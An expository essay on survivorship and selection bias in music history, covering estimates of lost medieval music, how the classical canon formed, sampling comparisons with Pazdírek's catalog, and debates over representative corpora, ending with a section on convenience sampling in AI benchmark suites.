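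These finds support his view that more sacred music is missing, but they provide little evidence of how many ballate are missing. Only one of the new sources he describes contained a ballata, which was already known. Finding just one known ballata would not be surprising even by Chao1's estimate.

Differences in loss between types of music distort the record more than the total loss does. Latin works are 21% of the surviving pieces in Cuthbert's count. Adding the lost pieces from his equal-popularity model raises their share to 29%, and adding the Chao1 minimums instead raises it to 31%, although Chao1 implies three times as many lost pieces overall. The model by Boneh, Boneh and Caron gives only 22%, but it could hardly have shown a large difference. The surviving manuscripts therefore probably understate the Latin share by around ten percentage points. That is a substantial error, but Latin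 works would still be a minority after correcting it.

### Still on the shelf, or gone?

Cuthbert worked from an inventory of all the sources he knew of, so a piece missing from his count has either perished or is in a fragment that nobody has found. For larger repertories, much of the missing music may be in libraries.

Moss, Hajič and colleagues (2025), in *The Rest is Silence*, applied Chao1 to RISM, an international catalog of musical sources held by libraries and other institutions. The catalog lists 48,524 composers. Treating each composer as a species, they estimated a total of at least 78,432, so the catalog covers at most 62%. Some of the roughly 30,000 missing composers may have music that survives uncatalogued in an attic or on a shelf, while others may have had every copy of their music destroyed, and the estimate does not separate the two groups.

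The estimate also depends on which libraries the researchers include. The ten largest collections have works by 20,778 composers, from which Chao1 gives a minimum of 32,989. This is correct as a minimum but far too low as an estimate of the total, because the full catalog lists 48,524. Small collections have many composers that the big ones lack, and the counts from the big ones barely reflected this.

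The same researchers estimated how much is missing from Cantus, a database of Gregorian chant, the unaccompanied melodies of the medieval Latin church. Cataloguers give every chant an identification number, so that it counts as the same chant wherever it appears. The dataset has 28,056 different chants from 261 manuscripts, and Moss and colleagues put its coverage at no more than 56.5%. (Their printed counts of chants found in one and two manuscripts would give about 60%.)

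Most of the missing chants could still exist. Hajič and Moss (2025), in *Knowing when to stop*, cite an estimate of about 30,000 surviving chant manuscripts, of which Cantus has indexed only a few hundred. About 5% of the chants that cataloguers entered between 1993 and 2020 were new to the database, and this rate did not fall, as it would have if the database were close to complete. True coverage is probably well below the 56.5% maximum. Only further cataloguing can show how much of the gap is permanent. Hajič and Moss point out that if medieval churches once had a vastly larger repertory, new chants might keep appearing at the same rate until the last surviving manuscript is catalogued.

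Coverage also varies with how much churches differed from one another. It is at most 69% for the chants of the Mass that change with the day, but only about 56% for those of the Divine Office, the daily round of prayer. Moss and colleagues suggest that the Office was easier to change because it was mainly the clergy's private prayer, while the Mass was public. The figures for some smaller categories are less reliable. Coverage of communion verses, for example, is at most 17%, but only four manuscripts in the dataset contain them.

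### Most of the books, but not most of the stories

Most works can survive even when most manuscripts are lost. Kestemont and colleagues studied medieval tales of heroes and knights in six languages and counted 799 surviving works in 3,648 manuscripts, including fragments. Using Chao1, they estimated that there were originally about 1,170 works, so 68% survive. They then used an extension of the method to estimate how many more manuscripts they would need to find before every work had at least two copies. This suggests that there were originally about 40,600 manuscripts, of which 9% survive. Historians who traced books from medieval library catalogues had made a similar estimate of about 7%.

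The two rates are compatible because a story needs only one surviving copy to survive. If each copy had an independent 9% chance of surviving, a story in one manuscript would have a 9% chance, a story in ten would have a 61% chance, and a story in thirty would have a 94% chance. The surviving stories are therefore a better guide to what medieval people copied and read than to everything authors wrote. The same is true of music, but a surviving ballata has fewer than two copies on average, compared with four to five for a surviving story, so more of the songs survived or disappeared by chance.

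Estimated survival varied greatly by language: 81% for Irish tales, 79% for German, 77% for Icelandic, 54% for French, 49% for Dutch and 39% for English. More than three times as many French manuscripts survive as Irish ones, but the Irish copies are spread more evenly across the works, so fewer tales depended on a single book.

The low English figure depends partly on which stories the researchers counted. Many people in medieval England read stories in French, and Daniel Sawyer, one of the researchers, says the survival rate looks more like those of the other languages once French tales written in England are included.

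Chao1 also treats manuscripts as independent sightings, although scribes copied them from one another. If a story's only manuscript burned before anyone copied it, no later copies could be made. *On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) simulates this process for French tales. In the simulations, scribes copied manuscripts for 250 years while some were lost, and for the next 250 years losses continued without any new copying. In the runs that best matched the real evidence, 40% to 50% of works survived, somewhat below Chao1's maximum of 54%, but only about 1% of manuscripts did.

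When Camps and colleagues applied Chao1 to their simulated survivors, it overstated the survival of works by a factor of two, which shows that the estimated minimum loss can be far below the actual loss. The survival figure for the real tales is not necessarily twice too high. A few of those tales survive in a very large number of copies, which the simulation did not reproduce, and the researchers think this difference explains why Chao1 did so much worse on their artificial data.

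### Music that left no trace

The formula works well when a sample is drawn from the whole of what it should represent. Moss and colleagues compared six editions of Beethoven's Bagatelles, op. 33, a set of short piano pieces, and found 38,785 differences of 81 kinds. Applied to a random 10,000 of these differences, Chao1 gave an estimate of 80 kinds. But no single bagatelle had more than 54 kinds, and studying one more closely would never have revealed the rest, because a piece without triplets, for example, can't have differences in how triplets are printed.

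A whole repertory can be missing in the same way. A work that had no chance of getting into any of the surviving books doesn't affect the number of works found once or twice, so the Chao1 estimate would be the same whether there had been ten such works or ten thousand. Wald had the same problem with the part of his imaginary plane where no returning aircraft had been hit.

Cuthbert accepts this limit. He notes that historians can't work out how much music there was in the thirteenth century from even the closest study of late fourteenth-century Italian music, and that the discovery of an unrelated repertory would upset his predictions. His estimates apply to the kinds of music in the surviving manuscripts. To learn about any other kind, historians need evidence from outside music books, such as a payment to a singer, an entry in a library inventory, or a poet's list of songs.

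## How did some of the surviving music become a canon?

In 1837 the Leipzig publisher Friedrich Hofmeister's monthly list of new music for the German-speaking countries included 113 original works for solo piano. Gustar searched for all of them in WorldCat and Copac, two catalogs that combine the holdings of many libraries. He found no copy of 42% of them. Another 12% survive, but he found no sign that anyone republished them. Publishers have kept reissuing only 13 of the 113 works ever since.

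A work could hardly become canonical without a surviving copy, but having one was far from enough. Of the 66 works that survive, 53 did not stay in print. Publishers kept reprinting 21 of those 53 for about 25 years, then reprinted them less and less over the next century. Even steady reprinting didn't guarantee a place in the canon, since the 13 works that stayed in print include pieces by Chopin, Schumann, Liszt and Mendelssohn, but also by Sigismund Thalberg and Henri Bertini, whom few concertgoers today would recognize.

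Gustar thinks these figures understate how many pieces were obscure, because a foreign piece usually reached a German list only if it had already sold well at home. Some of the missing 42% probably disappeared because few people bought them in 1837, which left few copies for libraries to collect.

### How old music gained authority

At the end of the sixteenth century, music rarely stayed in use for more than a generation. Besides the pedagogical canon that composers learned from and the performing canon that audiences heard, Weber identifies a scholarly canon, in which people studied music as theory. This tradition began in antiquity and for centuries had little to do with teaching or performing music. Weber considers the performing canon the most important and gives a tentative timeline:

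| Period | Main development |
|---|---|
| 1520–1700 | Composers study Josquin, Palestrina and Frescobaldi, but few old works stay in regular performance |
| 1700–1800 | Separate performing canons emerge in Britain and France |
| 1800–1870 | An international canon forms and moves to the center of musical life |
| 1870–1945 | Classics dominate concerts and later opera, but new works remain prominent |
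| 1945–1980 | Classics crowd out new works, and composers found their own organizations to perform them |
| Since 1980 | New works regain some ground, mostly outside the traditional halls |

When the Concert of Antient Music began in London in 1776, "antient" covered anything written more than about two decades earlier. Weber prefers to speak of several interlocking canons, which differed between cities and between kinds of music. By the 1860s, music by dead composers dominated orchestral and chamber concerts, but it probably didn't dominate opera houses until the early twentieth century.

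Weber identifies four bases for a work's authority. The first is craft, above all skill in counterpoint (combining independent melodies). Composers and other trained musicians admired this skill, but most listeners knew little about it.

The second is repertory. Performers often had practical reasons for keeping a piece in use. Weber suggests that festivals adopted Purcell's *Te Deum and Jubilate* because it was short and imposing and needed no special players. Handel's *Occasional Oratorio* lasted largely because it celebrated the government's victory over the Jacobite rebels in 1745, although critics thought it inferior.

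The third is criticism. The musicologist Joseph Kerman wrote in 1983 that performers determine repertories and critics determine canons. Weber thinks this goes too far, because musicians' standards shaped what critics admired, and critics sometimes just endorsed music the public already loved.

The last factor was ideology, the claim that great music improves society. From the early eighteenth century, writers contrasted great music with music written for money. Performances of Handel's *Messiah* affirmed the social order during political crises in England in 1784 and Vienna in 1848. By the middle of the nineteenth century, this thinking had also produced a ranking of genres, with Beethoven's quartets at the top, then symphonies, and waltzes and marches near the bottom. The ranking put even brilliant waltzes at a disadvantage, so the canon is a poor guide to how much dance music people heard.

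Works that dropped out of use seldom returned. Until after 1850, most old pieces in concert programs had been performed at least occasionally since they were new. The exceptions were usually by famous composers. In 1785 the Concert of Antient Music performed Handel's *Dixit Dominus* of 1707 after decades of neglect. Handel already dominated its programs, which gave the piece an advantage that an equally good work by a forgotten composer lacked.

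### Who decided what to print?

Before about 1850, publishers mainly issued new or fairly new music. Scholars then began to produce large collected editions of single composers. The Bach-Gesellschaft was founded in Leipzig in 1850, a century after Bach's death, and spent the next fifty years publishing his works. Such an edition includes everything its editors can find, so it gives a fair picture of one composer's output, but its sponsors have to choose the composer first. So a routine cantata by Bach got into print while an excellent one by a colleague stayed in manuscript.

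Other editors collected the music of a whole country in series called "monuments". Puentes-Blanco, Kokole and Vendrix trace these series to nineteenth-century nationalism and an interest in documenting each country's masterworks. The first German series began in 1892, the Austrian in 1893, the Spanish in 1941 and the British in 1951.

The people behind the Austrian series had official connections. *From Historical Concerts to Monumental Editions* (Cáceres-Piñuel, 2021) describes twelve concerts of early music at an international exhibition in Vienna in 1892. The organizers, the musicologist Guido Adler and Albert von Hermann, who worked at the ministry of culture and education, both supported the new series. The last concert launched Adler's separate two-volume edition of music by the Habsburg emperors Ferdinand III, Leopold I and Joseph I. The composers' rank very likely influenced the choice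 of their music.

In Spain, the musicologist Higinio Anglés founded a series of music editions within the state research council. María Gembero-Ustárroz, its current general editor, writes in the article by Puentes-Blanco and colleagues that the volumes strongly influenced the canon of early Spanish music because performers and scholars used them so often. Her account also shows that the choice of music depends heavily on convenience. Many church archives have no catalog, and private collections can be hard to access. The series doesn't pay its editors, and Spanish researchers get academic credit more easily for articles than for editions, which take much longer. Music is much more likely to appear in the series if it is in an accessible archive and a specialist is willing to edit it.

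The British series *Musica Britannica* originally promised "classics of English music not yet available in print". Its editors were calling pieces classics before most musicians could buy a copy. Yet printing the pieces didn't ensure that people performed them. Rebecca Herissone, who chairs the series, says that its large hardback volumes sit uncomfortably on a music stand, and the publisher offers separate performing material for only some of them. She says scholarly editing arguably has limited influence on how people perform.

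### What fits in a textbook

Teaching anthologies, which collect scores for music history courses, contain a much smaller selection. Meyer (2016), in *Leaving the Wolf's Glen*, used them to test his hunch that Carl Maria von Weber's opera *Der Freischütz* was falling out of the canon taught in North America. He expected its Wolf's Glen scene to be replaced by music from neglected groups.

He was wrong, at least about the *Norton Anthology of Western Music*, probably the most widely used collection of the 1980s and 1990s. Its editors dropped the opera's overture after the second edition but still included the Wolf's Glen scene in the seventh, published in 2014. By then the anthology had grown to 220 works, so the scene took up a smaller share of it. Because editors could add new music without removing much of the old, it was easier for a work already in the book to stay.

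Meyer warns that a work's absence may be weak evidence of its standing. Permission to reprint a copyrighted score may be hard to get, or no suitable scholarly edition may exist. Editors may leave out Beethoven's Ninth Symphony because it is too long and Mozart's *Eine kleine Nachtmusik* because everyone already knows it. Meyer doesn't measure how often each of these happens, but copyright probably keeps out mainly recent music, while limits on length probably keep out long works of any age.

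The availability of recordings also affected which pieces went into anthologies. By the late 1970s, publishers had enough recordings from every period to sell sets alongside the books. Editors also changed the selection deliberately, with a clear effort from the 1980s to include more women. An anthology therefore reflects both judgement and convenience, and readers can't tell from its table of contents which of them kept a piece out.

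### How fame produces more fame

Compilers of reference books copied heavily from earlier ones, so the books are not independent opinions about which composers mattered. In his thesis, Gustar drew 50 composers from each of four biographical dictionaries published between 1812 and 1900 and looked them up in the others and in later sources. The dictionaries were too dependent on one another for him to estimate the total number of composers from them.

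Compilers who copied from earlier dictionaries also copied their biases. Even obscure German or British composers had a good chance of an entry, while Russian or Portuguese composers needed considerable success to get one. Gustar argues that an entry in François-Joseph Fétis's dictionary of the 1830s made entries in later ones much more likely, and that these entries affected which composers scholars, publishers and concert promoters knew. Of 66 composers whom the nineteenth-century dictionaries covered steadily, 50 were still remembered a century later, compared with 22 of the 41 who had appeared only sporadically. The steadily covered composers may simply have been better, but they also had more publicity.

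Repetition alone can create enormous differences in fame. Gustar (2020), in *Fame, Obscurity and Power Laws in Music History*, counted about 58,000 performances at the BBC Proms, an annual London concert season, from 1895 to 2015. Of almost 2,500 composers, 44% had one performance, while Wagner had 6,100. The counts roughly follow a power law, in which the number of composers with x performances is proportional to 1/x^a, with a about 1.9. If a were 2, composers with ten performances would be a hundredth as common as those with one. Gustar found similar values for the New York Philharmonic's concerts and the British Library's printed music.

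He then built six simple models that produce this pattern even though no work is better than any other. In one, a promoter puts on four works a month from a list of 1,000. She picks the first four at random. After each concert, she writes the name of each work performed on a slip of paper and puts the slips in a bag. For each later place, she has a 90% chance of drawing a slip from the bag, which she then puts back, and a 10% chance of choosing at random from the full list.

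After a year the bag holds 48 slips. For a work that has had three performances, the chance of getting the next place is:

0.9 × 3/48 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 5.6%

A work that has never been performed has only a 0.01% chance of being chosen, so a work with a little early luck can be more than 500 times as likely to be chosen. After about ten years, the performance counts follow a power law with an exponent of about 2, and the works that got an early lead tend to keep it.

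In another model, listeners mostly copy what someone else heard the week before, and hits eventually fade. At any one time, the pattern of fame looks the same, so a power law can't show which process produced it. Gustar suggests that a general statistical principle, maximum entropy, makes such patterns likely under many processes.

How long fame lasts is more informative. At the New York Philharmonic in the twentieth century, composers' performance counts in one year had a correlation of about 0.75 with their counts the next year, and the correlation fell to 0.5 only for years about 70 apart. In the British singles chart of the 1990s, the correlation fell to 0.5 in three weeks. The orchestra's favorite composers thus stayed popular for longer than many of its listeners lived, which might suggest that they were simply better than the others.

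To explore this, Gustar added a quality score to a model in which friends recommend songs to one another, so that better songs were more likely to be recommended. The correlation then took more than twice as long to fall by half. But the correlation between quality and success was still only about 0.35, and the most successful songs often ranked slightly below the best. Gustar also points out that concerts, recordings and scholarship may reinforce one another. This would make fame last longer even if quality played no part, so a century of popularity is weaker evidence of merit than it seems.

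### Merit or advantage?

The names of Bach, Beethoven, Haydn and Palestrina are carved on Smith Music Hall at the University of Illinois. Scholars have argued for decades about whether such names reflect the best music or the preferences of the institutions that carved them.

The classic argument that works survive on merit comes from David Hume, who wrote in 1757 that fashion and envy fade with time, so a work that people in different countries and centuries still admire is probably good. Musicians' judgements support this view. In Weber's account, respect for contrapuntal skill persisted for four centuries, through great changes in style. Composers who imitated Palestrina or Bach also had a practical reason to choose good models, since they were trying to learn how to write. Weber quotes Robert Schumann's view that even the sonatas Beethoven and Mozart wrote quickly show the composers'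 mastery.

Critics of the canon ask who had a chance to enter it. Marcia Citron, in *Gender and the Musical Canon* (1993), argues that professional expectations shaped what kinds of music men and women wrote. With some important exceptions, women worked in less prestigious genres, so their music seldom became canonical. A canon also requires people to think of music as finished, repeatable works, and Lydia Goehr argues in *The Imaginary Museum of Musical Works* (1992) that this idea came to govern musical life only around 1800. Music that performers remade each time fits poorly into such a canon.

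The 1992 essay collection *Disciplining Music* applies similar criticism to musicology itself, with chapters on jazz, Rossini's Neapolitan operas and other subjects. Katherine Bergeron, one of its editors, argues that scholars absorb their field's standards and learn not to step outside them. This would help explain why the same composers keep attracting research.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Judges could assess every symphony fairly and still miss women who never had a realistic chance to write one or get one performed. The canon could consist mostly of very good music and still leave out much music of equal quality. Weber takes a middle position. He treats craft as a real and lasting standard, but says it could never have created a powerful canon alone, and that educated listeners used the canon to assert their superiority over others.

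Hume's test works best when people judge independently, and the copying among dictionaries shows that they often didn't. Ideally, we would rerun history several times and see whether the same works succeeded. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment that did this with pop songs. More than 14,000 people chose among 48 songs by little-known bands. Some saw no download counts, while the rest were divided into eight groups and saw only their own group's counts. Different songs succeeded in different groups. The songs that people liked best without seeing any counts rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but the success of the rest was hard to predict. Quality and cumulative advantage both mattered, at least for young people choosing free pop songs.

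Place of publication provides a rough natural experiment on why some music survived. In Gustar's study of 113 works from 1837, eight of the 35 first published in Leipzig stayed in print, compared with three of the 28 from Berlin and Vienna. He attributes most of the difference to the wider distribution of Leipzig's big publishing houses, but those firms may also have attracted better composers. Comparing works the same composer published in different cities would help separate the two explanations, but it would require a much larger sample.

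Rediscovered music offers another test of whether merit explains the canon. Vivaldi's *Gloria* became popular after lying unused for about two centuries, which supports the merit explanation, but Vivaldi was already famous for his concertos. Forgotten music by unknown composers would be better evidence, especially if listeners rated it alongside canonical pieces from the same years without knowing who wrote what. Even then, musicians who trained on the canon might prefer music that sounds most like it.

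A change of attribution avoids that problem because the music stays the same. Scholars now usually credit the six string quartets once published as Haydn's opus 3 to Roman Hoffstetter, a monk who admired Haydn. If ensembles now play these quartets less often but play Haydn's other early quartets as much as ever, the most likely reason is the loss of a famous name.

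## Does the canon misrepresent the music of its time?

To find out whether famous works fairly represent the music people wrote, bought and played, we need a list that includes works regardless of merit. We can then draw works from it at random and compare them with the famous ones.

Between 1904 and 1910, Franz Pazdírek produced the nineteen-volume *Universal-Handbuch der Musikliteratur*, in which he tried to list all the music then in print anywhere in the world. Gustar estimates that it contains about 730,000 works by some 90,000 composers. He chose 100 pages at random and, starting at the top of each, took the first work he could attribute to a composer. For comparison, he drew 200 entries from 1975 to 2007 editions of the Penguin guides, which are British handbooks to classical recordings, and another 150 from three broader catalogs of recordings.

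| Type of music | Works in print, 1904–10 | Record catalogs | Penguin guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo keyboard | 42% | 16% | 11% |
| Solo song | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| Vocal groups | 20% | 23% | 24% |
| Chamber and other solo instruments | 8% | 15% | 17% |
| Orchestra, band and concerto | 4% | 27% | 44% |

More than two-thirds of the works in print were piano pieces or songs, mainly for people to perform at home. These make up only 15% of the entries in the Penguin guides, where orchestral music is the largest category.

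The record catalogs help separate two kinds of selection. Record companies chose what to record, which raised the orchestral share to 27%. The editors of the guides then chose what to include, which raised it to 44%. Songs were fairly well represented in the catalogs but almost absent from the guides, which Gustar attributes to the editors' tastes.

He calculated that a published orchestral work was about 18 times as likely to have a recording as a published piano piece. That figure depends on only four orchestral works in the Pazdírek sample. If orchestral music were 8% of the catalog, which a sample of 100 can't rule out, the figure would be about nine. Either way, the gap is far too large to be sampling error.

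### How much of the gap is distortion?

Some of the gap exists because the lists cover different music. Pazdírek included popular music, such as opera tunes arranged for zither or mandolin, which a classical record guide would leave out. The guides also include music written after 1910. Gustar sampled the guides by picking the next disc listed on a random page, so a symphony with forty recordings was more likely to come up than one with a single recording.

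Pazdírek's catalog is also an imperfect record of musical life. It leaves out everything that stayed in manuscript or that musicians played without notation. Publishers often waited for an orchestral piece to succeed in concert before printing it, so the catalog probably understates how much orchestral music composers wrote. Counting its titles also gives a two-minute waltz the same weight as a symphony, and a piece that sold ten copies the same weight as one that sold ten thousand.

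The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the recorded canon misrepresents what publishers printed, but weaker evidence that it misrepresents what people heard. A concertgoer in 1905 might have heard more symphonies than zither arrangements, although a family with a piano probably didn't.

### Where a composer came from

Gustar drew a second sample of 100 composers from the same catalog, with one work by each, and looked for all 200 works and their composers in nine other sources, including library catalogs, a music encyclopedia and iTunes. He could not find 105 of the works or 47 of the composers in any of them. He calculated a "findability index" for each region, which is the average number of sources that mentioned a composer or work, as a percentage of the overall average.

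| Region | Composers | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Austria, Switzerland | 127% | 164% |
| Great Britain, Australia, South Africa | 150% | 108% |
| France, Belgium, Luxembourg | 85% | 67% |
| Italy, Iberia, North Africa | 78% | 31% |
| Russia, the Balkans, Eastern Europe | 71% | 67% |
| Americas | 28% | 39% |
| Netherlands and Scandinavia | 25% | 39% |

German works were about five times as easy to find as Italian ones, and British composers about six times as easy to find as Dutch and Scandinavian ones. These ratios are rough because the random sample of composers included only five from Britain and its empire and two from the Netherlands and Scandinavia.

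The choice of sources also affected the results. The nine sources included the British Library's catalog and Hofmeister's list of new music for the German-speaking countries, which was the only source for 17% of the works. A trade listing shows only that a publisher once advertised a piece, so the German figure partly reflects how well the German trade kept records.

The Penguin guides similarly favor music from close to home. Composers from Britain and its former empire make up 22% of those in the guides but 5% of those in Pazdírek's catalog. Gustar also rated the guides' composers by fame, from 1 for the top 50 to 5 for those outside the top 1,100 or so. The Germans and Austrians averaged 1.24 and the British 2.70, so a minor British composer was more likely to be included than an equally minor German one.

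### Was the nineteenth century drawn to G-flat major?

In 1988 the musicologist Hugh Macdonald published an article whose title consists of a treble clef, six flats and the time signature 9/8. The six flats indicate G-flat major, a "remote" key (one with many sharps or flats), and 9/8 is a compound meter (one whose beats divide into three). Macdonald argued that music moved toward remote keys and compound meters between Haydn and Richard Strauss. His examples came from composers such as Beethoven, Schubert, Chopin, Wagner and Verdi. He admitted in his last sentence that none of them combined the key and meter of his title.

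Gustar drew 19 testable claims from the article. He collected 375 works: 175 from IMSLP, an online library of scores uploaded by volunteers and institutions, and 100 from each of two dictionaries of well-known themes, one instrumental and one vocal. The evidence supported only five of the claims.

The main claim about keys held up. The 51 works from the second half of the eighteenth century had an average of 1.76 sharps or flats, and the 64 from the last quarter of the nineteenth had 2.28. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the true averages were equal. Macdonald was also right that nineteenth-century composers preferred remote flat keys to remote sharp ones. Of the 13 nineteenth-century works with at least five sharps or flats, ten were in flat keys. If each key were equally likely to be sharp or flat, the chance of three or fewer sharp keys would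 be:

(1 + 13 + 78 + 286) / 2¹³ = 378/8,192 ≈ 4.6%

The numbers on top count the ways to get zero, one, two or three sharp keys among 13 works. The result is fairly weak evidence, because someone who tests 19 false claims at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one to pass by luck.

Nearly all the claims about meter failed. Compound meters did not become significantly more common in the nineteenth century, and triple meters were no more common in opera than elsewhere. Even after 1875, fewer than 4% of the works were in 9/8. Composers did use a wider range of time signatures before 1750 than in the following half century, which was the only claim about meter that passed.

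Gustar also found that remote keys were more common in keyboard music than in other music in all five periods compared, from 1750 to 1900. This contradicts Macdonald's suspicion that composers avoided remote keys in keyboard music before about 1850 because tuning made them sound unpleasant.

Macdonald's mistake about meter is easy to make. He found more examples of compound meters late in the century because there was more music of every kind. Gustar quotes an estimate that publishers worldwide issued about 1,000 titles in 1800 and 20,000 in 1870. If 2% of titles had been in 9/8 in both years, a historian could find 20 examples from 1800 and 400 from 1870.

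Macdonald's claims about meter failed even though more than half of Gustar's sample came from the dictionaries of famous themes, so the canon can't explain all the failures. These claims failed mainly because Macdonald had counted examples without counting everything else. Gustar found no evidence that music as a whole shared the canon's move toward remote keys, but he had so few works per period that he could easily have missed a modest trend.

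He also allows that Macdonald may have been describing a real change in taste among the great composers. Macdonald did write about where "expressive music" was heading, though he didn't define the term. The article may be sound as a study of how Chopin or Wagner used remote keys.

### Famous piano pieces lean toward sharps

In the same data, keyboard works in the dictionary of instrumental themes were in sharper keys than average, while those on IMSLP, many of them obscure, were in flatter keys than average. This was true in all seven periods that Gustar could compare.

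He investigated using a new sample of about 260 piano works from several sources. Each sharp in the key signature counted as +1 and each flat as −1, so D major scores 2 and E-flat major −3. The gap appeared again, with works from the dictionary averaging 1.14 sharps higher than those from IMSLP.

Having sharps in its key signature doesn't make a piece famous, so Gustar looked for traits connected with both fame and key. A trait could contribute to the gap only if it was more common in one sample than in the other and if works with it differed in key, on average, from works without it. This is the same logic as the selection-bias formula.

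Domestic music, meaning salon pieces and easy solos for amateurs, is a good example. It averaged −1.18, compared with −0.46 for other works, a difference of 0.72. It made up 22% of the IMSLP sample but only 6% of the dictionary sample. Multiplying 0.72 by the 16-point difference in share gives 0.12 sharps. The same multiplication gives roughly his figures for two other traits:

| Trait | Share on IMSLP | Share in the dictionary | Difference in average key | Contribution to the gap |
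|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic music | 22% | 6% | 0.72 flatter | 0.12 |
| Composer in the top 200 | 34% | 86% | 0.82 sharper | 0.43 |
| Recording available by 1952 | 18% | 88% | 0.73 sharper | 0.49 |

These contributions overlap, because famous composers wrote less domestic music and record companies recorded more of their work. Together they explain 0.51 sharps.

The composer's age explains another 0.30 sharps. Composers between 30 and 49 wrote 43% of their piano works in sharp keys, while those over 50 wrote only 19%. Works by composers over 50 made up 28% of the IMSLP sample but 5% of the dictionary sample. The remaining 0.33 sharps or so are left to chance and causes Gustar couldn't test. He found no significant contribution from period, region, difficulty, or whether a piece was major or minor.

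He tested many possible explanations on a fairly small sample, so how much each one contributes is less certain than the gap itself, which he had found twice. He also could not explain why composers in their thirties would favor sharps. A difference of one sharp is small compared with the full range, from seven flats to seven sharps. But the finding shows that choosing works for their fame can change a sample in ways no one intended or would think to check.

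### Four composers and the rules of form

Some influential theories of tonal music rely heavily on a few composers, and this bias has affected what students learn about how composers wrote. In *A Bevy of Biases* (2022), the music theorist Justin London counted the examples behind these theories. Bach, Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven account for 62.5% of the analyses that Heinrich Schenker published and 96.3% of the musical examples in a standard book on sonata form by James Hepokoski and Warren Darcy. Theorists neglect whole categories of even these four composers' work, including Bach's cantatas and the masses and operas of Haydn and Mozart.

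London quotes a guess by another theorist, Markus Neuwirth, that Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven wrote perhaps less than 5% of the music composed in Vienna between 1770 and 1810. The small share would matter only if the three wrote differently from their contemporaries, and Neuwirth asked whether they did. London says nobody knows, because theorists have not studied enough of the other composers' music.

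Neuwirth examined works by Koželuch, Pleyel and Clementi, all contemporaries of Haydn, and found that several features scholars had treated as exceptional in Haydn were commonplace. The scholars could have made this mistake even if they had described Haydn's music perfectly, because whether a feature is exceptional depends on what other composers wrote.

William Caplin avoided the problem in his 1998 book on classical form. All his examples come from Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven, but he names the three composers in his title and claims to describe only their music. Readers may still apply his categories to the whole period.

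Teaching adds another layer of selection. De Clercq suggests treating "music as taught" as a separate population. He cites a study by Christopher White, who found that augmented-sixth chords, a type of chromatic chord, make up a larger share of the chords in theory textbooks than in the music of the period. A student could easily conclude that composers used them more often than they did.

### What should a corpus represent?

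Researchers who analyze pop songs by computer have the same difficulty. They usually build their corpus, the collection of pieces they study, from a ready-made list such as *Rolling Stone* magazine's 500 greatest songs. *Diversity in Music Corpus Studies* (Shea, Reymore and colleagues, 2024) argues that this reproduces the prejudices of whoever made the list, including racism and sexism.

As a remedy, they resample a list of successful songs to move the shares of women and non-white artists toward set targets. Each target is the geometric mean of a group's share of the list and its share of the US population. For example, if women were 4% of the artists on a list and 50% of the population, the target would be √(0.04 × 0.5), or about 14%.

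De Clercq replied in December 2025 that the new corpus represents "music as imagined", rather than music as heard or produced. Every song in it still comes from a list of hits, so the corpus can't show what less successful musicians were doing. The method also didn't consistently bring the share of non-white artists closer to that of the US population. The share rose from 1.5% to 14% in country music, but in hip-hop it rose from 98.2% to 99%, further from the national figure.

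De Clercq also criticizes his own work. In a 2011 study of rock harmony, he and David Temperley wrote that it didn't matter whether the songs on the *Rolling Stone* list were the greatest, as long as they were rock songs. He now says this was wrong. He and Temperley have since discovered that they may have had different populations in mind.

In *Response to Trevor de Clercq (2025)*, Shea, Reymore and colleagues (2025) reply that their corpus does represent music as heard, because every song in it was popular. They point out that popularity has no single correct measure. For example, a song that a thousand people each play once has as many plays as one that ten people each play a hundred times. They add that using a ready-made list only moves the bias from the researcher to someone else.

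De Clercq has the better argument about averages. If a researcher changes the proportions of a corpus, its average tempo describes a mix of music that nobody made or heard. But the other side has a good reason to include more artists from small groups. In a corpus of 200 country songs, 1.5% is three songs, which is too few to compare with anything. Survey researchers often oversample small groups and then weight the results back to the true proportions. The same could work here, but only if somebody first measured those proportions, and de Clercq complains that nobody had.

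Shea and colleagues accept that their corpus may be statistically biased, and they recommend checking whether different corpora give the same result. This is sensible advice, but if all the corpora come from lists of hits, their results could match and still be wrong for the rest of the music.

### Which claims can the canon support?

In their reply, Shea and colleagues quote the musicologist Alan Marsden, who says that no sample is representative "in the abstract". A sample can represent a population only in particular respects. The canon is likewise good evidence for some claims and poor evidence for others.

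The canon is good evidence about itself. The Penguin guides, for example, show which composers their editors favored, and a random sample from Pazdírek would not. The canon can also prove that a musical practice existed. Chopin wrote his "Black Key" étude in G-flat major, so at least one composer in the 1830s used that key, regardless of how the piece became famous. But the canon can't prove that a practice was absent, because one missing from famous works may have been common in forgotten ones.

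Claims about what was typical, rare or exceptional are the least safe because they depend on proportions, and the Pazdírek comparison shows how wrong the canon's proportions can be. Adding more canonical works wouldn't fix this; a historian needs a broader list, or at least a good estimate of how much more likely some kinds of music were to become canonical.

Comparisons within the canon are safer if selection affected both groups equally, but this needs checking. Keyboard music looked sharper than average in the dictionary of famous themes but flatter than average on IMSLP. Anyone who compared genres using only famous works could have got the direction of the difference wrong.

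Selection may also be stricter for some periods than for others, which can distort apparent trends. In Gustar's piano sample, top-50 composers wrote 21 of the 29 works from before 1800, but only 31 of the 136 from the second half of the nineteenth century. Much of the obscure early music had probably dropped out of his sources. If the later works seem more varied than the earlier ones, composers may have become more adventurous, or more music by minor composers may have survived.

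## How do tasks get into benchmark suites, and how do they leave?

Tasks are selected for benchmark suites much faster than works were selected for the canon. Before a task can count toward a model's published score, somebody has to record it, find a cheap way to mark the answers, and keep it when removing unsuitable items. The companies that develop models then have to adopt the test, which stays in use until they drop it. Each stage has a rough counterpart in music, but at two of them the selection can run in the opposite direction.

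### Tasks that left a record

A lot of work leaves no usable record. When a programmer talks a colleague out of a bad design over lunch, the conversation is valuable, but nobody writes down the problem and its solution. A bug fix in a public software project, by contrast, is almost a test item already, because it leaves a description of the problem, the code before and after, and often an automatic check that the fix works.

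Notation similarly limited which music survived. Players around 1400 rarely wrote down their dances, so most are lost. But people still do the unrecorded work that is missing from benchmark suites, so a researcher could observe it.

Benchmark designers often use whatever tasks are already available. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Of these benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, another 27.0% used it for part of the test, and only 17.1% used any random sampling.

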